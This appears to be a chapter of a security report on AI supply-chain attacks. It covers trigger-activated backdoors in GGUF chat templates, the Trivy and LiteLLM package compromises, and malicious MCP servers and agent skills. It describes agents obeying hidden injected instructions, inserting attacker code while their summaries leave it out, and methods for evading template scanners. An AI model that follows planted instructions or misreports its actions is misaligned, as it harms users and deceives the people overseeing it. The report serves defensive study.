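Mir2k's template was crude because the strange command appeared in the first answer. Pillar Security had shown how to make a template much harder to notice. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described an altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini that behaved normally until someone asked for the HTML code of a web page, and then inserted a malicious script into it. The 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues, written with researchers at Fujitsu, tested the idea systematically.

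The attacker in this study downloads a GGUF file, replaces its chat template and publishes the result in a new repository. They cannot change the weights or access the training data or the victim's computer. The victim is a developer or an organisation that downloads the file and assumes the template is the original.

Call the conversation m, and let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from it. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase t and an instruction p. The altered template T′ then works as follows:

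- T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains t
- T′(m) = T(m), if it does not

The altered template inserts the instruction p as a system message before the operator's own, where models have learned to give instructions the most authority. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. Without the trigger, the altered template and the original produce identical text, so testing with other questions won't expose the change. The attacker doesn't have to send the trigger, because they pick a phrase that the intended victims will type themselves.

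Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with about 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, both with and without the trigger phrase, which separates the effect of the attack from any effect of the phrase itself. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", added to simple factual questions, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the trigger and the altered template together, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

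Accuracy on the triggered questions varied widely around the average. Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% correctly, while Qwen3-4B answered 67.6% correctly. Among the Llama models, accuracy under attack fell steadily as size increased, from 19.2% for the smallest to 0.2% for the largest. This fits the study's explanation that the attack exploits obedience to system messages, so models that follow instructions better also follow the attacker's instructions better. The study does not establish that this is the cause, and it tested only models from 2024 and 2025, not newer ones.

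In another experiment, the phrase "include references if relevant" triggered models to insert a link chosen by the attacker. The models included a visible link in 90% of triggered answers on average, and a link hidden in an HTML comment in 81%. The rate was 67% when the link had to be encoded, so the study's headline figure of over 80% applies only to unencoded links. No model produced the link without the trigger.

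The researchers also repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang) and found little difference between the engines. Each engine ran the same template and passed much the same text to the model, so switching engines is no defence unless the new engine ignores the template in the file.

### Why filters on input miss the added text

An application that guards against prompt injection usually checks the user's message when it arrives and each tool result when it returns. Both checks happen before the inference engine runs the chat template stored in the model file. An instruction that an attacker has placed in the template therefore enters the prompt unchecked.

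A filter could instead examine the prompt after the template has run. The instruction added by the template would be in that prompt, but in the place where the operator's instructions normally appear. To identify it as foreign, the filter would need access to what the operator wrote.

Fogel and colleagues measured the consequences for agents with two standard tests, in 3,868 episodes including control runs. AgentDojo gives agents tasks in settings such as banking and travel, and the attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants, such as paying the wrong account. Agent Security Bench places a hostile tool among legitimate ones, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses it. The rates below are for the altered template.

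| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On Agent Security Bench, agents sometimes chose the hostile tool even when the template did not prompt them to, so the effect of the attack is the difference between the last two columns. For GPT-OSS-20B, the attack roughly doubled the rate at which the agent chose the hostile tool.

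Qwen3-8B resisted better, but rarely by refusing outright. In about 46% of the AgentDojo attacks that failed against it, the model focused on the user's task in its reasoning and passed over the planted instruction. In another 28%, it reached its text limit before it could act, which a higher limit might prevent. In every successful attack, the model had explicitly prioritized the attacker's instruction in its reasoning.

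The defences supplied with the two tests hardly helped. Marking off the text that tools return had no measurable effect on AgentDojo, and a similar method on Agent Security Bench only reduced Mistral-8B's attack success rate from 83.0% to 78.7%. Warning the model not to obey injected instructions reduced the rate to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. All of these methods reword or rearrange the prompt. A hostile template cannot rewrite a rule that a separate program enforces on the agent's actions, such as a block on sending data to unknown addresses, but the study did not test such rules.

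### Treating the model's output as untrusted

In all these cases, the damage comes through the model's output. Output that depends on untrusted text is itself untrusted, but an altered template makes that rule hard to apply because the user sees no untrusted text. If the user has typed an ordinary question and the agent has not opened any web pages, a program that tracks whether a session has read outside material would class the session as clean. It is safer to treat everything a model writes as untrusted, from its first answer, unless someone has reviewed the template. Even CaMeL, an agent design that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions, needs the planning model to receive a prompt that has not been tampered with.

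Mir2k relied on a person to run the model's command, and timdedid relied on an agent. Attackers evidently expect some people to run strange commands when asked. In late November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, attackers created at least 3,501 Hugging Face pages that led visitors through GitHub to a site with instructions to paste a command into Windows. Many people would distrust such a site, but they may be less wary of a model that runs on their own computer and has answered sensibly for a week, particularly if the command looks like a technical fix.

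An agent can run a malicious command without a person pasting it. Requiring approval before each command gives a person the chance to stop it, but the attacker's text may have shaped both the command and the model's explanation that the person sees. 黃 passes on the advice to turn off automatic execution. ThreatRoundup recommends running agents with command access in a disposable virtual machine that holds no real accounts. This is the stronger measure because it limits the damage even when the person approves the wrong command.

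An altered template can also make a coding agent add malicious code to the software it writes, which is less obvious than a malicious command. Fogel and colleagues altered the template of a model used with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In five runs where the developer typed "make it production ready", the agent tidied up the web application as asked but also added a line that loaded the attacker's script. Its summary of the work didn't mention that line. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the finished application. Developers should therefore review code written by a model as they would a stranger's, and compare it with the previous version instead of relying on the agent's summary.

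In a demonstration with Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, the words "Card Number" and "CVV" on a checkout page triggered the attack. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. The researchers gave the engine the altered template as a separate file, so these runs did not test delivery inside a GGUF file, though the prompt would have been the same.

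### Reviewing, replacing and scanning templates

Defenders can use the separate-file option too. ThreatRoundup advises teams to pass a template they have reviewed to the engine with llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` setting, so that an attacker's template embedded in the model file never runs. The replacement has to match the format the model learned in training, or the model's answers get worse. It also doesn't protect against altered weights or a program appended to the file.

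The company that trained the model is the natural source for a reviewed template. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and displays any differing lines. An added condition is easy to see in such a comparison, but so are the many harmless changes publishers make when they adapt templates to other engines or add their own system prompts. Models that call tools or process images often need a custom template to work at all, which, as Fogel notes, helps a malicious one go unnoticed.

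Some tools run the template and check its output. *ggufdoctor* runs it on a fixed set of conversations and compares the resulting prompts with those produced by the source model's template. This would catch a template like Mir2k's, which changes every prompt, but it misses one that changes the prompt only when a certain phrase appears, unless the test conversations contain that phrase.

Static scanners read the template's code without running it. *c4nary* looks for branches that depend on a message's contents, among other signs, so it can work even when the trigger is unknown. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks both the template and the bytes after the last tensor, and can build a clean copy with the same weights. Fogel and colleagues point out that attackers can also adapt to static scanning by encoding the trigger or spreading the condition over several parts of the template, without changing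 the template's behaviour.

黃 cites the security company Spectrum Security, which warns that switching to safetensors prevents attackers from hiding a program in extra data at the end of a model file, but the format still relies on a separate chat template that they can alter.

### Who is responsible for the template

Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later Hugging Face replied that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it planned no immediate change. The makers of LM Studio, a desktop application for running local models, answered on 20 June that users are responsible for reviewing and downloading trusted models. When Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, neither company had committed to a fix.

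Hugging Face has a point, in that the attack breaks no barrier on the site. A publisher uploads a file, and a user chooses to run it. But the display it mentions was part of the complaint. Fogel found that a repository's page showed only the template from its first GGUF file. An attacker could put a clean template there and a hostile one in the smaller version that most people download, and a careful user who read the page would approve the wrong text. LM Studio's answer has a similar weakness, because its search screen did not show templates at all. Both replies leave the checking to users without giving them what they would need to do it. (Pillar Security sells a product that flags malicious GGUF files, so it gains from this complaint, but the complaint is easy to verify.)

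Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates to Hugging Face. The site's automatic scans, which look for known malware and unsafe code, raised no warning on the one the researchers documented. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and model scanners also raised no alert on the live Mir2k files.

### How much weight to give to rarity

Malspark's five models amount to about one in 114,000 of the templates it examined. Other scans also found very little. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson analysed about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026, found roughly 50 distinct templates worth reading, and judged the attack plausible but so far unused. The project page of *Canary*, the scan behind the c4nary tool, reports 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty tried to run code on the computer, and only four manipulated the model's answers. One of the four,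 which inserted a link and told the model to conceal the reason, came from a repository with "test" in its name and may have been an experiment.

These numbers are lower limits, since a scan finds only what its rules describe. *Canary* claims no false positives, but that doesn't measure how many templates it missed, and the same page describes its findings as prompts for review, not verdicts. Hodgkinson narrowed the material to about 50 templates, but three months later Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct ones, so Hodgkinson's analysis may have merged or overlooked some variants. It also predates the November attacks, so its conclusion that nobody was using the method no longer holds.

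Even if the scans missed nine out of ten harmful templates, a GGUF file chosen at random would almost certainly have a harmless one. The laboratory results show a high chance of harm for someone who does run a bad template. People also don't choose files at random. They search for a new or uncensored model by name, and Mir2k's names were designed to appear in those searches. The danger is therefore small for a user who downloads a well-known conversion for ordinary chat. A company that builds a product on a volunteer's file, or anyone who gives a local model access to a command line, has more reason to guard against it.

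The 180,000 repositories contain only 3,130 distinct templates, so Hugging Face could have each template reviewed once, record its hash, and put a warning on any file whose template nobody has approved. An attacker could still hide an instruction from the reviewer, but could no longer replace a clean template with a malicious one four days later without triggering the warning.

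## The moved Trivy tags and the poisoned LiteLLM releases

Downloading only from the original publisher avoids copies altered by others, but it doesn't help when attackers can publish under the original name. In March 2026 attackers did this to LiteLLM, a Python library that many AI applications depend on. They uploaded two malicious versions to its genuine page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python packages. They had apparently stolen the publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner they had tampered with five days earlier. LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process afterward, but in October an attacker used the new process to publish malware again.

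### The break-in at Aqua Security

Trivy searches software for known vulnerabilities. Its developer, Aqua Security, also publishes trivy-action, an add-on that runs the scanner inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds. Software projects use such services to test every change and publish new releases. The build machines usually hold passwords and access tokens for uploading the finished product, so a scanner that runs on them is a valuable target.

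The chain of attacks began with a clean-up in which Aqua replaced only some of its credentials, so a hacking group called TeamPCP still had a way in. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the group took over aqua-bot, an account that Aqua used for automated tasks, on 19 March. The group published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4, and moved nearly all the version tags of trivy-action to hostile commits. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that both the release and the commits contained code that collected credentials from the machine they ran on.

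BoostSecurity counts 75 moved tags out of 76. Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised* gives 76 out of 77 and cites the GitHub security advisory on the attack. Future AGI sells a competitor to LiteLLM, but it has no obvious reason to misquote this number. In both counts, one tag was not moved, so the sources disagree only about how many tags there were. Future AGI also says that the attackers moved all seven tags of a companion add-on, setup-trivy, and that the attack took place between 17:43 and 20:38 UTC.

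The compromise is tracked as CVE-2026-33634. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* notes that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

### Why a commit hash kept the old code

A GitHub workflow is a file that lists the steps of a build. To run somebody else's add-on, the developer writes the name of its repository, an @ sign, and then a tag, branch or commit hash. GitHub looks up that reference each time the workflow runs and executes whatever code it finds.

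A moved tag therefore has the same effect here as in the `acme/reader` example. On 19 March the attackers force-pushed trivy-action's tags, changing which commits they pointed to on the server. The next build of any project that named one of those tags ran the hostile code, with access to any secrets available to that step. Nothing had changed in the project itself for its developers to review. Projects that named the full hash of an earlier commit still received that commit's code.

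Even a pinned workflow could still receive the malicious scanner, 0.69.4, if the add-on downloaded the newest version when it ran.

### What LiteLLM does, and how the attackers reached it

Each company that sells access to language models has its own programming interface. LiteLLM lets developers send requests to many of these companies through a single interface, as ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains, so an application can switch models without a rewrite. An organisation can also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server between all its applications and the model providers.

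According to Penligent, a gateway may store the organisation's keys for every provider, issue keys to its teams, record prompts and answers, and pass calls to MCP servers. An attacker can therefore gain much more by breaking into a gateway than into an ordinary application. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that LiteLLM has 92 million downloads a month and lists NVIDIA, Netflix, AT&T and Okta among its users. Many other people have it without choosing it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers install it as a transitive dependency.

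LiteLLM's builds used Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why a compromised scanner could do so much damage. First, the build did not specify a Trivy version. Second, all its steps ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service. Third, that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries for Docker images (packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run), so Trivy could read them even though a scanner has no use for them.

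HackerNoon's *i spent 48 hours responding to the litellm supply chain attack* (2026) places the theft on a GitHub Actions machine instead. LiteLLM's executives are in a better position to know, and BoostSecurity also traces the attack through CircleCI. If they are right, the moved trivy-action tags probably did not reach LiteLLM, because those tags are for GitHub workflows. The CircleCI job more likely installed the malicious scanner itself, Trivy version 0.69.4. In that case, LiteLLM could have avoided the attack by pinning an earlier Trivy version, whereas projects that used trivy-action needed to pin a commit hash.

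On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes that they uploaded the packages directly, bypassing the project's normal release workflow. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so a developer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

The two versions started the malware in different ways. In 1.82.7, it was in one of the gateway's files and ran only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Each time Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in its package folder and can execute lines in them, so any later use of Python in that environment would run the malware, even for an unrelated task. Willison pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) that installing the package was enough to expose the machine.

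The malware collected SSH keys (which give access to other computers), cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. ITPro reports that the malware also tried to spread across Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run an organisation's applications) and could install a backdoor that fetched more programs later.

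### Six minutes after the upload

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, found the malware because his computer stopped responding. FutureSearch's account of the attack gives this order of events:

1. Cursor started an MCP server on his machine.
2. The server required LiteLLM but did not fix its version. The installer fetched 1.82.8, which the attackers had uploaded six minutes earlier.
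3. Python started, read `litellm_init.pth` and ran the malware.
4. The malware launched another Python process to carry on its work. This process read the same file and launched another, and the copies multiplied until the machine ran out of memory.

Programmers call this runaway copying a fork bomb. Snyk attributes it to a mistake by the attackers, who had no reason to crash a computer they were trying to steal from. McMahon traced the problem to the newly installed package and found the `.pth` file, whose contents the attackers had encoded twice. He published his findings, and within an hour they had spread to Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

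Without the mistake, McMahon might have noticed nothing. Others could still have found the malware, since Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) claims that the company's automated tools blocked both versions within seconds. But Sonatype sells those tools, and they protect only its customers. Everyone else needed a public warning, which the crash helped to produce.

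Cursor started a program, the program's installer fetched a package, and Python ran it. The attack did not use prompt injection, and did not need hostile text to reach a language model or a model to choose an action. Cory Michal, the head of information security at the software company AppOmni, also distinguished it from prompt injection in comments to ITPro. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) quotes Jim Fan, an AI director at Nvidia, warning of a different but real risk, that attackers could manipulate agents through infected text files.

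Many of the usual protections for agents would therefore have made no difference. Asking the user to approve each tool call would have been too late, because the malware ran when the server started. A filter for suspicious tool descriptions would have found nothing, since the server itself was legitimate. A lock file listing an earlier LiteLLM version would have prevented the infection, as would a rule against installing packages less than a day old. Pinning only the MCP server's version would have left LiteLLM's version unpinned.

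### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM states that both versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, blocking further downloads. HackerNoon puts the quarantine at about 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload. Sonatype, writing on the day of the attack, reported that the versions were available for at least two hours. HackerNoon may have relied on LiteLLM's information, so the closeness of their figures isn't strong evidence against Sonatype's.

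The difference matters most to people checking whether they installed a bad copy. LiteLLM tells them to check everything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00, which covers all three estimates. Dholakia and Jaff say the company had worked with PyPI to delete the packages by 16:00. The longer window also makes sense because an organisation's own package cache may keep serving a file after PyPI has blocked it.

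According to Sonatype, LiteLLM is normally downloaded three million times a day. That rate would mean about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes, or 250,000 in two hours. These figures count downloads of every version, including repeated downloads by automated builds, and many projects would have specified an older version. The number of infected machines was therefore probably much lower.

### Estimates of the number of victims

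Better evidence came in August, when researchers examined the stolen data. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including domains belonging to Amazon Web Services, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another security company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations.

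This method starts from the data the attackers obtained, so it avoids most of the problems with download counts. But a domain in the stolen data does not prove that its owner installed LiteLLM. A supplier's machine may hold a login for a customer's system, and almost any developer's machine may hold a key for AWS. Some companies also own several domains. The count could be too low as well, since attackers may hold data that is not in the archive. The two estimates are similar, but if both companies studied the same material, the second adds little confirmation. About 2,500 is a reasonable estimate of how many organisations had information exposed, but not of how many ran the malware.

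### Why the official Docker image was clean

LiteLLM also distributes its gateway as a Docker image. The company says people who used the official image in March were safe because its dependencies were pinned to fixed versions and the build did not use the compromised PyPI packages. Anyone who built their own image that day by running `pip install litellm` without a version number could have received the malware.

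The fixed list kept the malicious PyPI release out of the image, but it could not have stopped the attackers from publishing their own image. Dholakia and Jaff say that the Docker registry credentials were in the same environment as the PyPI ones, so the attackers may well have had both. They apparently used only the PyPI credentials, so the image stayed clean partly because of what the attackers chose to target.

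### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases for six days and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to investigate. It also compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code and published the hash of each verified file. On 30 March it released 1.83.0 through a new process.

Most of the changes addressed the causes Dholakia and Jaff had identified. The developers split tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read a publishing password. They pinned the GitHub add-ons in their builds to exact commits, started doing the same on CircleCI, and planned a waiting period before adopting new versions of other packages.

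They also planned to replace the stored PyPI password with trusted publishing. PyPI recognises a particular build workflow and gives it a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent password to steal. They added signatures to Docker images using a tool called Cosign, so users can check that an image came from LiteLLM's release process.

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade-press report, describes further controls in place by October. Releases went through a private repository, nobody could move an existing Docker version tag, and only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office could publish. These were strong defences against a repeat of the March attack, because a thief could not have used a password taken from a build machine.

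### The compromise of 21 October

On 21 October, LiteLLM's release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) confirms this in its incident reports, and the security companies Wiz, Socket and Aikido analysed the files independently. PyPI offered the package from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the Docker tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to infected images until as late as 14:20. TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies noticed the attack within six minutes, but the package stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after that.

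In its first explanation, LiteLLM said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, and that an internal LiteLLM gateway had stored such responses in its logs. An attacker had supposedly broken into the gateway and taken the tokens. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both reported this theory. LiteLLM has since warned that parts of its early updates were wrong or incomplete, and it treats an analysis from 23 October as the definitive account.

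The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises that analysis. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM had accidentally put a configuration file containing the master key to a deployment of the company's experimental platform for AI agents in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform used a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation to propose code changes on GitHub. This token gave the attacker control of every repository. An agent that proposes changes does not need that much access, and a token limited to its task would have made the leaked key far less useful. The attacker then altered automated builds to extract secrets from them and obtained two engineers'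 tokens.

The restriction to one office laptop could still have stopped the release, but the team had relaxed it earlier that week so that two engineers could send out bug fixes every day. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release together, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

IT-Administrator reports that, in the final steps, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off a branch's protection and replace the release workflow. The new workflow took its source code from a repository called `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the genuine `BerriAI/litellm` only by a hyphen. One engineer's account started the release, another approved it, and a third account deleted the workflow's records.

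| Control in place after March | Attack it would stop | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | Upload with a stolen PyPI password | The attacker ran the workflow that PyPI trusted |
| Signed Docker images | An image from outside the release process | The release process signed the malicious image |
| Fixed Docker version tags | Replacement of an older version | The attacker published a new version |
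| Branch protection | An unauthorised change to the workflow | The owner's token could switch it off |
| Approval from one office laptop | Approval from a remote computer | The team had relaxed the rule that week |

The first three controls in the table worked as designed. They establish where a package was built, so they could not help once the attacker controlled LiteLLM's real release process and built the package there. Branch protection and the laptop rule were meant to keep attackers out of that process, and both failed because of decisions about access. Aqua's incomplete change of credentials had made the March attack possible, and LiteLLM made a similar mistake with a key that it knew was public.

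According to a Socket analysis reported by Help Net Security, the malicious image's build records named `Berri-AI/litellm` as the source. A person might easily have overlooked the extra hyphen, but a program that checked for the exact name could have rejected the image despite its valid signature.

### The effect on users in October

The October malware again ran whenever Python started. TecnoAndroid describes three added files that started it, including a `.pth` file and one called `sitecustomize.py`, which Python also loads automatically. Running pip, Python's package installer, to check for the bad version could therefore trigger the malware again. LiteLLM advised users to delete the files without starting Python, stop the background process, and preferably rebuild the environment with version 1.106.2.

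Besides the usual cloud and developer credentials, the malware looked for login files for Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to read the provider keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway's database. Socket cautions that this code shows what the attacker wanted but does not prove that the theft succeeded on any particular system. Wiz, however, saw the attacker begin testing stolen AWS keys for access to AI models about four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines. Criminals can use such keys to run expensive models at the victim's cost.

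The Vanguard USA cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0, taken from public PyPI data. Socket puts normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or about 230,000 in the same period. If traffic was normal that day, roughly four in five downloads were of other versions, many presumably because users had pinned a version. The 49,000 excludes Docker, and nobody has published an estimate of how many organisations were infected.

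Pinning an older version would have protected Docker users too. The `main-stable` tag moved to the malicious image within minutes of that image's release, although organisations running the tag might have expected a long-tested version. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that such a tag also makes the later investigation harder. A configuration file that specifies `latest` does not show which image ran, so the organisation has to find the image's exact identifier in its records.

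LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and said it was cancelling every token connected to its internal systems. Since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored key. This leaves no key for an attacker to steal, but it would not have prevented the October release by itself, because the attacker did not need to steal the key. The decisive protections are narrower token permissions and an approval step that a stolen token cannot complete.

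The company has also introduced a private registry that will give organisations with access the most serious security fixes before the public receives them. LiteLLM (2026) explains that attackers can use AI agents to study a public fix and work out how to exploit the flaw before users have updated. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release escaped the October attack, which supports having a separate channel. But users of the public package will remain vulnerable for longer to flaws that the company has already fixed for others.

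## Malicious MCP servers, skills and plug-ins in public registries

The attackers who published malware as LiteLLM first had to steal access to its release process, but publishing something new usually takes only a free account. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) lists npm and five specialised sites (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP and Smithery) as registries for MCP servers, and describes thousands of community-contributed servers. Skills have their own registries. In 2025 and 2026 attackers used both kinds of registry, mostly by offering copies of useful tools and waiting for people or their agents to install them.

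### One added line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software, including invoices and password resets. Postmark maintains an MCP server on GitHub that lets an agent send email through the service, but it had not published the server on npm, so the name `postmark-mcp` was free there. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company copied the code from GitHub and published it on npm under that name.

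Versions up to 1.0.15 worked like the original. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address controlled by the publisher.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email an invoice to a customer. The model produces a tool call with the customer's address, a subject and the text. The host may show this call to the user, who sees nothing wrong and approves it. The server receives the call, adds the hidden address and passes the message to Postmark. It then correctly reports to the model that the message was sent.

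The tool's description still said that it sent email, so a reviewer who read it would not have noticed the copying. A scanner for tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool's definition) would also have found nothing. A firewall that let the server contact only Postmark would probably not have helped, because Postmark itself delivered the copies. The evidence was in the server's code and in the sender's email logs, where Koi advises users to look for the publisher's domain. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless program.

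### How long users had trusted the package

The publisher went through all the clean versions of the package in about two days. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) also dates the package's upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. These dates contradict Koi's account, in which the tool worked properly for months and became part of developers' daily routine before it turned malicious.

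Postmark said the publisher "built trust over 15 versions" but didn't say how long that took, and a reader could easily assume months. A version number is poor evidence of a package's age, since a publisher can release any number of versions in an afternoon. The date of the first release is more useful. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September, so a rule against installing anything first published less than two weeks ago would have blocked every version. A one-day wait would have stopped the LiteLLM malware in March, but it would have let version 1.0.16 through on 18 September.

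The download counts are also consistent with the package having been available only briefly. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while ThaiCERT, relaying an article in The Hacker News (2025), reports 1,643 in total. That total includes downloads of the clean versions, and automated mirrors and scanners probably account for some of the rest.

Koi estimated the amount of stolen mail from the package's 1,500 weekly downloads. It assumed that a fifth of them led to active use, each at a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. On those assumptions, 300 organisations lost a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi calls the result a guess, and none of the assumptions comes from a measurement. ThaiCERT nevertheless quotes Koi's chief technology officer as stating as fact that the line of code stole thousands of emails. The confirmed facts are that the malicious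 version was on npm for about eight days and that it copied mail wherever it ran. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) advises anyone who used the package from mid-September to assume exposure.

When Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying mail until their users removed them.

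### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. Its users can add skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 Koi checked all 2,857 skills on the site and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

These skills claimed to track cryptocurrency wallets, summarise YouTube videos or do other popular tasks. Their instructions looked professional, but a section headed "Prerequisites" listed another program to install first. Windows users had to download a ZIP file whose password kept antivirus scanners from inspecting its contents. Mac users had to copy a script from a text-sharing site into the command line. The script installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent out to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

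The skill itself could therefore be ordinary text with a link that either the user or the agent could follow. Neither has much reason to question a request to install something, because a person who has just chosen a skill expects some set-up work, and an agent reads a skill in order to do what it describes.

The blockchain security company SlowMist also investigated ClawHub. One program it examined imitated a system dialogue to obtain the user's password, then collected documents from the desktop and other folders, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem*. SlowMist warned its clients about 472 skills. Unit 42 reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the marketplace's first weeks.

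| Count | Skills flagged | Skills checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by 16 February 2026 | 824 | More than 10,700 | Just under 8% |
| SlowMist, alerts to clients | 472 | Not given | Unknown |
| Bitdefender, first weeks | Not given | Not given | About 17% |

The companies counted at different times and by their own rules, so the figures don't conflict. Koi's second count probably includes skills that ClawHub had already removed, so the share available on any one day would be lower than the table suggests. All four figures count listings and don't estimate how many people installed a malicious skill. One campaign can easily create hundreds of listings, and many ClawHavoc skills were near-duplicates whose names differed only in a few random characters at the end.

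The six malicious skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Two were working search tools for Polymarket, a betting site, but a line hidden in their code gave the attacker control of the machine during an ordinary search. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's settings file, which can hold access keys, to an outside website.

After these reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills available for download. One had its malicious command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another had passed ClawHub's automated audit, though it directed users to a text-sharing site as ClawHavoc had. OpenClaw deleted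 all five when Unit 42 reported them.

Five missed skills are weak evidence that screening failed overall without a count of how many the new checks caught. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, now also sells Koi's product, so both sets of findings promote the same business. The padded file and the mistaken pass are more persuasive than any total because each shows a specific weakness that ClawHub can test and fix.

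### Clean copies that turned hostile on skills.sh

In July 2026 an attacker used skills.sh, a registry owned by the web-hosting company Vercel, to distribute altered skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from the attacker's GitHub history and archived copies of the registry. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to Paperclip's and copied the genuine project into it.

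| Date in 2026 | What the attacker's listing offered |
|---|---|
| 5 July | Unaltered copies of the genuine skills |
| 6 July | The same skills, with malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | Skills accompanied by a malicious set-up document |
| 30 July | As before, plus code that ran automatically when someone installed the copied Paperclip program |
| 2 August | Nothing, after Vercel and GitHub removed the campaign |

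The main file of each skill described a legitimate task. If Paperclip wasn't installed or running, the file directed the agent to a separate set-up document, which contained a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website. Skill authors often split instructions between files so that an agent loads only what it needs, but here the split also meant that anyone who reviewed just the main file saw no dangerous command. Some of the skills sent the agent to the set-up document through another skill.

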